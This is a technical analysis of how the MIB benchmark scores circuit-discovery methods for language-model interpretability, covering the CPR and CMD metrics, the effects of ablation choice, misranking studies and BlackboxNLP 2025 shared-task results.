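A method that scores edges at random gets a CMD of about 0.75, even though its circuits are useless. A signal has to pass through several edges to affect the answer, and a random circuit usually leaves out at least one of them. A random circuit with half of the edges, for example, contains all of a particular three-edge path only one time in eight. Faithfulness therefore stays near 0 up to the 50% circuit, then reaches 1 at 100%, where the circuit is the full model.

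Only the 100% point then contributes to CPR, with a weight of 0.25, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is about 0.75. Arad and colleagues report random CMD scores from 0.68 to 0.75 across the 11 model-task pairs, and Edin and colleagues list random CPR scores from 0.25 to 0.32. These scores also confirm that MIB uses a linear size axis, because the random CMD would be about 0.95 on a logarithmic axis scaled to the same length.

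The full model adds 0.25 to every method's CPR, however bad the method's circuits are. A CPR below 0.25 therefore means that faithfulness was negative at some sizes. Information flow routes had a CPR of 0.09 on IOI in Llama-3.1, so the nine smaller circuits together contributed −0.16. On average, the model had less preference for the right name with only one of those circuits intact than with everything ablated.

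The straight line between 50% and 100% also covers half of the axis with no measurements in between. If a random circuit stayed at 0 until it had 90% of the edges, the true area under its curve would be much smaller than 0.25.

### Scores above 1

A CPR above 1 means that, averaged over circuit size, the circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The highest CPR in the comparison by Edin and colleagues was 3.54, for GIM on IOI in Gemma-2. Excluding the full model's fixed contribution to that score, the smaller circuits have an average faithfulness of about 4.4. GIM evidently separated edges that help from edges that hurt, but the resulting circuits poorly describe how strongly Gemma-2 itself favors the right name.

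How far CPR can rise above 1 depends on the model as well as the method. A method can raise CPR a lot by leaving out components that push the model strongly away from the right answer, but if the model has no such components, even an ideal method may stay close to 1. A CPR of 2 on one task is therefore not necessarily a better result than a CPR of 1.1 on another.

CMD treats overshooting and undershooting alike. A circuit with f = 3 and a circuit with f = −1 are both 2 away from the full model, although the first strongly favours the right answer and the second favours the counterfactual. Because overshooting has no upper limit, neither does CMD, and a method that is good at finding helpful components can have a worse CMD than random scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with their own method, JuntaLearner, which searches for sets of components that do the most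 damage when patched at the same time. Across 12 pairs of models and tasks from MIB, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

*Query Circuits* proposes a measure that limits the effect of such extreme values. It clips the distance from the full model at 1 and reverses the scale, so that 1 is best and 0 is worst. Circuits with f = 0.8 and f = 1.2 both score 0.8, and any circuit with f of 2 or more scores 0. A circuit that far overshoots the full model therefore lowers an average no more than an empty circuit does.

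### Comparing nodes with edges

Some methods select nodes or even single neurons instead of edges, so MIB needs a common measure of size. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit contains only some of a node's neurons, each outgoing edge counts in proportion. Arad and colleagues write this weighted edge count as

|C| = Σ |Nᵤ ∩ N_C| / |Nᵤ|

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges (u, v), Nᵤ is the set of neurons in the sender u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means one entry of any activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output has 768 entries. If a circuit keeps 192 of them, each of the head's outgoing edges counts as a quarter of an edge. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

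Including a whole node therefore adds many edges to a circuit, especially in early layers. A head in GPT-2 Small's first layer is followed by 11 layers, each with 12 heads that take three inputs and one MLP block that takes one. The head has 11 × 37 = 407 edges to these layers, plus one to the MLP block in its own layer and one to the output, for a total of 409. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges. If a first-layer head matters only because it affects one later head, an edge method can include just that one edge, while a node method has to include all 409.

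Those 409 edges are almost 1.3% of the model, so a node circuit limited to 1% can't contain even one complete first-layer head. Mueller and colleagues ran their node methods at the level of neurons, which allows a small circuit to include part of a node.

The rule is reasonable because a node circuit doesn't show which of a component's connections matter, which makes it a less specific hypothesis than an edge circuit. But a list of 20 heads may be easier to study than a list of 2,000 edges, and the weighted edge count doesn't account for that. Mueller and colleagues report that edge circuits outperform node circuits at equal weighted edge counts, but node methods might do better under another measure of size.

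### Averaging over tasks

A leaderboard needs one number for each method, so its makers must also combine results from different tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues give both a plain average and a separate average taken after a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts each result to a number between 0 and 1.

Tasks where faithfulness can rise far above 1 have the most influence on the plain average of CPR. For EAP-IG-inputs, the four IOI results supply about half of the total across the 11 pairs. A method can therefore move up the ranking by overshooting further on IOI, even if it does slightly worse on the other tasks.

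A sigmoid reduces the influence of very high scores. The standard version is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Applied directly to CPR, it would turn an increase from 0.5 to 1.0 into a gain of 0.109, but an increase from 3.0 to 3.5 into a gain of only 0.018. This can reverse a ranking, as in an invented comparison of two methods on two tasks:

| | CPR on task 1 | CPR on task 2 | Plain average | Average after the sigmoid |
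|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.825 |
| Method B | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.856 |

Method A has the higher plain average because of one very high result, but Method B scores higher after the sigmoid because it does fairly well on both tasks. The sigmoid would matter much less for CMD, since most CMD results lie between 0 and 0.75, where the curve is almost straight.

The sigmoid applies the same curve to every task, whatever range of CPR the task allows, so it doesn't put the tasks on a common scale. A circuit also still scores higher for exceeding the full model. The sigmoid also leaves the mixture of tasks unchanged, and more than half of the pairs require an answer label. An average is hard to compare when a method has results for only some pairs, and Edin and colleagues leave it blank in those cases.

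### Why a perfect score can miss part of the mechanism

Neither CPR nor CMD measures completeness, which is whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, not whether the rest of the model could produce it without the circuit.

For example, if two heads are interchangeable, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, so its CPR and CMD can both be excellent.

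Wang and colleagues looked for gaps in the IOI circuit by removing groups of heads, but a full test would involve removing every possible group. A circuit of just 30 components has more than a billion groups, and MIB would need a separate test for every method, model, task and circuit size.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a cheaper test of whether the model depends on a circuit. They ablate the circuit itself and calculate

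kill = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The kill score is 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component under study. In the example with two interchangeable heads, a circuit scores 0 if it contains only one of them and 1 if it contains both. But a circuit can also get a high kill score because it contains components that the model relies on for almost everything. The net score therefore subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to the model's other tasks.

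The choice of measure can change which method looks best. In tests of three models on five tasks each, Matryoshka Attribution beat the default version of JuntaLearner on faithfulness in eight of the 15 cases, but JuntaLearner had the higher kill score in 12 and the higher net score in 13. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods are trained. Matryoshka Attribution is trained by patching everything outside the circuit, as in the faithfulness test, while JuntaLearner is trained by patching the circuit itself, as in the kill test.

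## When the score prefers the worse circuit

CPR and CMD can rank discovery methods correctly only if better circuits tend to get better faithfulness scores. One reason to doubt this is that the same circuit can score very differently when researchers change the details of the test.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the test procedures of seven earlier papers and found that no two were alike. They then varied the procedure while keeping published circuits fixed.

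When Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They had described the circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads outside the circuit. This leaves every connection between the circuit's heads in place, including ones that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every connection outside the circuit, the score rose to almost 150%, as they report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, a LessWrong post about their paper. The circuit as Wang and colleagues described it therefore favours the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

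The score fell when Miller and colleagues took the replacement signals from one other prompt instead of an average, although for edges this difference wasn't statistically significant. It also fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only at those the circuit leaves out. Prompts in which the right name comes second, like the one with Nick and John, scored consistently higher than prompts in which it comes first.

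The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real IOI prompts. Some single prompts scored above 10,000%, presumably because the model's logit difference on them was close to zero, and few scored near 100%. The 87% figure is therefore a poor description of what the circuit does on a typical prompt.

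The largest change was on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit picked the right sport on many prompts under mean ablation, but on none when the replacement signals came from another prompt. That other prompt was always about an athlete from a different sport, so its signals pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. Ablating the entire model had the same effect: accuracy was 33% with averages, which is what guessing would give, and 0% with signals from another prompt. (The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and weren't looking for a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.)

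A mismatch between ablations can also make a discovery method look worse than it is. In the two Tracr models that Conmy and colleagues used, the reference circuits include edges that only zero ablation can reveal, because their signal never changes. Miller and colleagues dropped these edges and adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges. With counterfactual signals, ACDC and the two adapted methods then recovered the circuits perfectly, although ACDC had originally scored only 0.200 on the list-reversing program.

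Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't have a best circuit until researchers also choose an ablation. An IOI circuit has to include the part of the model that determines that a name should come next if researchers use zero ablation, but not if they replace activations with their average over similar sentences. A reader of their post replied that a clear enough question determines the correct ablation, and Miller and colleagues agreed. If so, scores under different ablations are answers to different questions, but a benchmark has to use the same question for all methods.

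Seth and colleagues cite this work to support their warning that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Its experiments mostly rescore individual circuits and compare methods only on the two Tracr models. The results make such reversals plausible but provide little evidence of how often they happen.

### Choosing between two circuits of equal size

If a new procedure raised or lowered every circuit's score by the same amount, the better circuit would still come first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October 2026, Chuqin Geng and colleagues tested whether the better circuit still scores higher. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size on 14 tasks. Four tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym) have published circuits in ordinarily trained models. In Acronym, GPT-2 Small predicts the letters of an acronym. The other ten tasks use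 InterpBench models, which have built-in circuits.

Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, mainly by the KL divergence between its output and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured Q, the share of the circuit's answers that matched the full model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of valid answers. They always measured Q under resampling, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals from another prompt, the donor. Each test prompt had three donors. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the better faithfulness score.

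The first experiment involved no discovery methods, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. Geng and colleagues edited the reference circuits by swapping some of their components for others from outside. The edits ranged from one component to three quarters of the circuit, with 30 random versions of each. These are the shares of misranked pairs among the edited circuits:

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
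|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The circuits and their Q values are the same in all three columns, so the differences along a row come from the ablation used to measure faithfulness. On Greater-Than with zero ablation, the score ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

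On the InterpBench tasks, Geng and colleagues also compared each edited circuit with the built-in one. With resampling, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on faithfulness in 50 of 1,769 comparisons, always with a gap in Q of less than five points. With zero ablation, this happened in 539. These results support MIB's choice to use signals from real prompts rather than zeros, although MIB uses one matched counterfactual for each prompt, whereas Geng and colleagues used three donors.

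They then repeated the comparison with circuits from four discovery methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times per task with different prompts and took circuits of the same size as the reference. Each pair consisted of two circuits that the same method had found for the same task. On the four tasks with trained models, the results were:

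| Method | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in Q when misranked, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the metric made little difference. Across all four methods with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. A higher logit difference counted as better in this experiment, as it does in CPR. Geng and colleagues did not test a measure like CMD, which penalises a logit difference above the full model's.

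EAP-IG can find good circuits and still have a high misranking rate under resampling. Its IOI circuits gave the same answer as the full model 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 94.7% for ACDC, 90.5% for EAP and 85.6% for Edge-SP. If all of a method's circuits are about equally good, it is hard for any score to rank two of them correctly. On the InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's misranking rate was only 2.5%, because most of its circuits had a perfect Q and ties don't count as misrankings.

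### Whether the worse circuit is really worse

In most misranked pairs of circuits from discovery methods, the preferred circuit was only slightly worse than the other. With resampling on the four trained-model tasks, the median gap in Q was 0.67 points, and 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a gap of five points or more. On IOI, for example, 100 prompts with three donors each give 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap, and a gap that small could easily reverse with a new set of 100 prompts. The misranking rates therefore probably include many pairs in which neither circuit is clearly better.

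KL divergence and Q also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "John" a probability of 55% and "Nick" 45%. Circuit A gives them 95% and 5%, while circuit B gives them 49% and 51%. Only circuit A gives the same answer as the model, so it has the higher Q. But circuit B's probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.007 against 0.69 for circuit A. Under Geng and colleagues' definition, a score that ranks B first has misranked the pair, even though B is arguably the better description of the model. When faithfulness and Q both use resampling, a misranking may only be a disagreement between two reasonable measures.

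Q also depends on resampling, so it doesn't measure how a circuit behaves inside the intact model. On Greater-Than, zero ablation and resampling often rank circuits differently, but this doesn't show that resampling is right. Q has some independent support, because the built-in InterpBench circuits scored between 97% and 100%, and the average score generally fell as the edits grew larger. But on Docstring, even the published circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them.

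### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking partly to what they call context distortion. Ablation replaces the signals outside a circuit, including some that feed into components inside it. Those components then compute their outputs under conditions that may never occur in the intact model.

Suppose a head in circuit A copies the right name only while it receives a steady signal from an MLP block outside the circuit. Zero ablation removes this signal, so the head stops working and circuit A scores badly. Circuit B contains only less important heads that don't need the signal, so it may score higher. One could argue that the MLP block belongs in circuit A. Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent such supporting inputs explicitly and test whether their sources are part of the circuit.

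To test the explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least half a point. Some pairs consisted of a discovered circuit and the reference. For some of the model's components, they restored the incoming signals that the intact model would have supplied over connections outside the circuits. They left all other replacement signals and the circuits themselves unchanged. They counted a repair as successful if the KL divergence on both sets of prompts then favoured the circuit with the higher original Q.

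The search started by restoring the signals into 80% of the eligible components and went down in steps to 5%, trying ten random choices at each step. It found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, restoring the signals into 5% of the eligible components was enough, which typically meant 17 connections into a single component.

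The ranking of two circuits can evidently depend on a few signals from outside them, but it is less clear that distorted signals caused the original misrankings. Each pair had up to 50 attempts at repair, and one success was enough. Arbitrary changes to the signals would presumably reverse some pairs too, since two circuits can be ranked in only two orders (apart from ties). Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, so how many is unknown. Repairs had to work on a second set of prompts, which guards against repairs that work only on the first set but doesn't show that the particular signals mattered. The restored signals may also carry information about the answer that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

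### What a high score establishes

Faithfulness can distinguish a good circuit from an arbitrary one even when it is too coarse to distinguish two similar circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compared published circuits with random ones. Its random circuits consist of complete paths from input to output, so they are harder to beat than circuits built from random edge scores, which often fail because a link is missing. The circuits found by hand for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

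The same two circuits failed all three of the stricter tests that Shi and colleagues designed:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

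The two Tracr circuits passed all three tests, which suggests that circuits can meet the standards, at least in artificial models. An induction circuit in a small model passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a test with too few prompts can miss a real difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens.

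The failures on minimality matter for benchmark scores. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little change in faithfulness. A method that returned the whole Greater-Than circuit would therefore be about as faithful as one that returned only the necessary half. MIB favors smaller circuits, but the whole reference circuit has less than 1% of GPT-2 Small's edges, and differences within that range hardly affect CPR or CMD.

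Shi and colleagues also found a problem with removing a circuit to see how much damage this does. On IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit changed the model's performance more than ablating the entire model did when they used counterfactual ablation, but not when they used zero ablation. The kill score that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed, which compares the two changes, would exceed 1 when this happens. It can supplement faithfulness, but it is also sensitive to the choice of ablation.

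### What a fixed protocol can and cannot fix

MIB removes one of the problems that Miller and colleagues found. It scores all circuits by the same procedure, so a method can't gain an advantage because its inventors chose a more favourable test. MIB's larger test sets also make small differences more reliable than they would be with 100 prompts, except on MCQA, which has only 50.

But using a fixed protocol doesn't show that the ranking would hold under a different one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no metric is perfect and that the metric, like the counterfactual, helps define the task. Context distortion also remains a problem, because the same replacement signals may disrupt one circuit more than another. If some methods tend to select components that counterfactual signals disrupt less, those methods will score higher for a reason unrelated to how the intact model works.

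The misranking rates don't translate directly into error rates on a leaderboard. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of one size from the same method, whereas MIB compares different methods and combines ten sizes. Gaps between methods can also be much larger. On IOI, EAP-IG's circuits averaged 7.6 points higher in Q than EAP's, more than ten times the median gap in the misranked pairs. Most of the misranked pairs were near-ties, so a large lead on several tasks is unlikely to be a misranking of this kind, but a lead of 0.01 in CMD might be.

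Averaging over sizes and tasks cancels only errors that don't consistently favour one method. A method whose circuits suited the ablation throughout would keep its advantage. To check for this, researchers could rescore the submitted circuits with mean ablation or a second set of counterfactual prompts and see whether the methods' ranking changed.

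## What the comparisons found

Mueller and colleagues concluded from MIB's baseline results that EAP-IG-inputs, the version of edge attribution patching that blends the embeddings, does best on average on both CMD and CPR. But the ranking of the methods varies a good deal from one model-task pair to another. The table gives each method's CMD scores on the public test prompts, where 0 is best and scoring edges at random gives about 0.7. "Node IG" is node attribution patching with integrated gradients, "Routes" is information flow routes, "Exact" is exact edge patching and "Mask" is uniform gradient sampling.

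| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP, mean ablation | Node IG | Routes | Exact | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 | – | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.83 | – | – |
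| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | – |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 | – | – |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 | – | – |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.66 | – | – |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | – |
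| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Average of 11 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.191 | 0.320 | 0.606 | – | – |

EAP-IG-inputs leads plain EAP by only 0.007 on average, because of one pair, IOI in Qwen-2.5. Without that pair, EAP would be ahead (0.068 against 0.073). EAP-IG-inputs has a clearer lead on the private test prompts, where it stays ahead without the Qwen pair (0.073 against 0.086), mostly because EAP's score on ARC Easy in Llama-3.1 worsens from 0.11 to 0.20.

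EAP's advantage on MCQA and ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1 also appears on the private prompts, but it is smaller. In Qwen-2.5, its lead of 0.01 on MCQA becomes a deficit of 0.04 on the private prompts. MCQA has only 50 test prompts, so a change of this size isn't surprising.

CMD no longer separates the leading methods on two of the pairs, IOI and arithmetic in Llama-3.1. EAP and both versions of EAP-IG score 0.00 or 0.01 on them, so a new method could do worse but has almost no room to do better.

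EAP-IG-activations matches or beats EAP-IG-inputs on all the IOI pairs and on arithmetic, but falls far behind on both ARC tasks in Llama-3.1. It does well on ARC Easy in Gemma-2 and on IOI in Llama-3.1, so only the combination of ARC and Llama-3.1 is difficult for it. A smaller suite could easily have left that combination out.

### When the signs are wrong

On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP in all 11 pairs, even where their CMD scores are equal. This seems to be partly because EAP often gives edges the wrong sign.

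MIB ranks edges by absolute score for CMD and by signed score for CPR. For the same circuits, CPR can't be lower than 1 − CMD. For example, if circuits are on average 0.01 away from a faithfulness of 1, their average faithfulness is at least 0.99. A method's CMD therefore sets a minimum for the CPR that its absolute ranking would get. EAP's signed ranking gets a CPR below this minimum in five of the 11 pairs.

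| Task and model | EAP's CMD | Minimum CPR with absolute scores | EAP's CPR with signed scores | EAP-IG-inputs' CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.04 |

In these five pairs, EAP would have had a higher CPR if Mueller and colleagues had ignored the signs, even though signed ranking should raise CPR by leaving out harmful edges. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, its signed ranking did no better than random scores, which got a CPR of 0.28. EAP evidently found many of the edges that matter there but did not separate the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

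Exact patching has the opposite problem on the same pair. Its CPR is 1.21, but its CMD is 0.49, so only its signed ranking gives useful circuits. This may be because the absolute ranking adds too many harmful edges before the helpful ones that offset them. In GPT-2 Small, exact patching has the best IOI scores of all the baselines, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30.

### Masks, nodes and ablations

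The learned mask has a CMD close to that of EAP-IG-inputs on the two IOI pairs where Mueller and colleagues could run it, but it does clearly worse on MCQA in Qwen-2.5. Its scores are probabilities, which are never negative, so ranking components by absolute or signed score gives the same order. Its CPR on the IOI pairs is therefore close to 1 (0.97 and 0.98), well below the 1.85 and 1.63 of EAP-IG-inputs. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the mask is trained to reproduce the model's output rather than to select only helpful components.

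They also report that node circuits do poorly on both metrics, probably because each node counts as so many edges. Node circuits do poorly on CMD in every model-task pair, but not always on CPR. Node attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any baseline on MCQA in Gemma-2 (1.71) and in Llama-3.1 (1.87, against 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs). On both ARC tasks in Llama-3.1, its CPR is 0.26, about the same as for random scores, even though MCQA and ARC have the same answer format and similar counterfactuals.

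Information flow routes do worse than random scores on IOI in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 and slightly worse on ARC Challenge. The exception is arithmetic, where the method's CMD is 0.22 and its CPR of 0.89 is well above EAP's.

The ablation used to find a circuit makes a larger difference than the choice between EAP and EAP-IG. Switching EAP from counterfactual to mean ablation worsens its CMD in all 11 model-task pairs and raises the average from 0.075 to 0.191. Mueller and colleagues also tried learned replacement values on three pairs. On IOI, these were no better than means in GPT-2 Small (0.30 against 0.29) and only slightly better in Qwen-2.5. They helped more on MCQA, scoring 0.11 against 0.21 for means, but counterfactual ablation, which MIB's scoring may favour, scored 0.07.

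### Combining the scores of several methods

Three teams entered the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 competition with eight methods. The organisers, Arad and colleagues, found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. None of the teams invented a replacement for EAP-IG that worked on every pair, and two built on its scores.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, on the theory that each is biased towards different components. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum, which favours an edge if any method gives it a high score, or the minimum, which favours an edge only if all three do.

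Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to give Edge Pruning a better starting point. It converts the scores into initial probabilities of keeping each edge, then trains the mask for 1,000 steps. The trained mask has no signs, so they either copy the signs from EAP-IG-inputs or use the gradient of the metric with respect to each mask value. The hybrid ensemble averages the sequential ensemble's scores with those of the three EAP methods. These are the CPR scores on the private prompts:

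| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

About three quarters of the hybrid ensemble's gain comes from IOI in GPT-2 Small, where exact patching alone gets 2.39. The parallel ensemble does much worse than EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA, so averaging can also make a good ranking worse. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because Mondorf and colleagues chose Edge Pruning's settings separately for each pair by minimising CMD − CPR on the validation prompts, while Mueller and colleagues used the same five steps of EAP-IG everywhere.

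Mondorf and colleagues report that the hybrid ensemble and EAP-IG-inputs tie on CMD at 0.03. But their figures for EAP-IG-inputs match those that Mueller and colleagues list for EAP-IG-activations. The figures Mueller and colleagues list for EAP-IG-inputs average 0.04, which would give the ensemble a very small lead.

### Choosing better edges from the same scores

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they built a circuit from them. They had found that an edge's sign can depend on which prompts its score is averaged over. Across ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of the edges with non-zero scores changed sign for GPT-2 Small on IOI, and 6.5% did for Qwen-2.5 on MCQA.

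They therefore used bootstrapping, which means drawing new training sets of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed. They did this ten times and calculated an interval for each edge's score:

mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10

An edge stays only if its whole interval is on one side of a threshold. If the threshold is zero and an edge's ten scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge stays. Dividing by √10 makes this filter lenient, because the spread across bootstrap samples already measures how uncertain the original average is. Without that division, the interval would run from −0.019 to 0.059, and the filter would remove the edge.

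Ranking edges by absolute score can select too many harmful ones. In their second change, they fill a set share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then choose the rest by absolute score. The best share differs between tasks and models, so they tuned it for each pair.

Nikankin and colleagues also replaced greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. It selects the edges with the highest total score, subject to a size limit and a rule that every intermediate node has at least one edge in and one edge out. In early experiments, the total scores were much higher than with greedy search, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. The researchers take this as evidence that EAP-IG's scores don't fully reflect the edges' true importance. Interactions between edges could explain the mismatch.

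Bootstrapping raised CPR on all six validation pairs. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it raised CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but also raised CMD from 0.03 to 0.28, perhaps because the filter removed edges that the larger circuits needed to match the full model. The runs on the public test prompts therefore combined integer programming with bootstrapping for CPR and with the fixed positive share for CMD. These combinations beat greedy search in eight of 12 comparisons. All four losses were in Gemma-2, and none of the improvements in CMD was larger than 0.003.

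For EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.62, while Mueller and colleagues reported 3.20 in MIB. Nikankin and colleagues built circuits by greedy search, while Mueller and colleagues took the highest-scoring edges, which may explain some of the difference. In the competition's official results, Nikankin and colleagues' combined method scored 3.01 on the same task and model, close to MIB's figure for the EAP-IG baseline. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare even when both use MIB's prompts and formulas.

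### Scoring whole paths

Brunello and colleagues entered a method called Isolating Path Effects, which scores complete paths from the input to the output. Suppose heads X and Y both feed head A, which feeds head B. Patching the edge from A to B changes what B receives through A from both X and Y. According to Arad and colleagues, Isolating Path Effects changes only the part of the signal that follows one chosen path.

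On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the method has a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, close to the scores for exact patching. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its CMD is 0.57 and its CPR is 0.35, only slightly better than random. Exact patching shows the same contrast between the two models.

### What the empty cells leave out

Most methods have scores for only some of the 11 pairs, so their overall averages are not comparable. Arad and colleagues point out that a missing score doesn't necessarily mean a method is slow, since a team may have lacked memory or run out of time before the deadline. Methods can instead be compared on only the three pairs the competition required: IOI in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, and MCQA in Qwen-2.5.

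| Method | Pairs with scores | Average CMD on three pairs | Average CPR on three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 11 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 11 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 11 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| Exact edge patching | 3 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 3 | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 3 | 0.03 | 1.83 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' combined method | 9 | 0.04 | 1.55 |
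| Isolating Path Effects | 3 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

The baselines' scores come from the public prompts and the entries' from the private ones, so differences of 0.01 in CMD mean little. (For Isolating Path Effects, the competition's two results tables place the third score under different tasks. The averages here assume that it belongs to MCQA.)

EAP-IG-activations has a better CMD than EAP-IG-inputs on these three pairs, but a worse one across all 11 because of its results on ARC in Llama-3.1. EAP-IG-activations is also one of the four parts of the hybrid ensemble, and nobody has reported whether the ensemble has the same weakness. The ensemble's first place in CPR is based on only two small models, and IOI makes up two thirds of the average.

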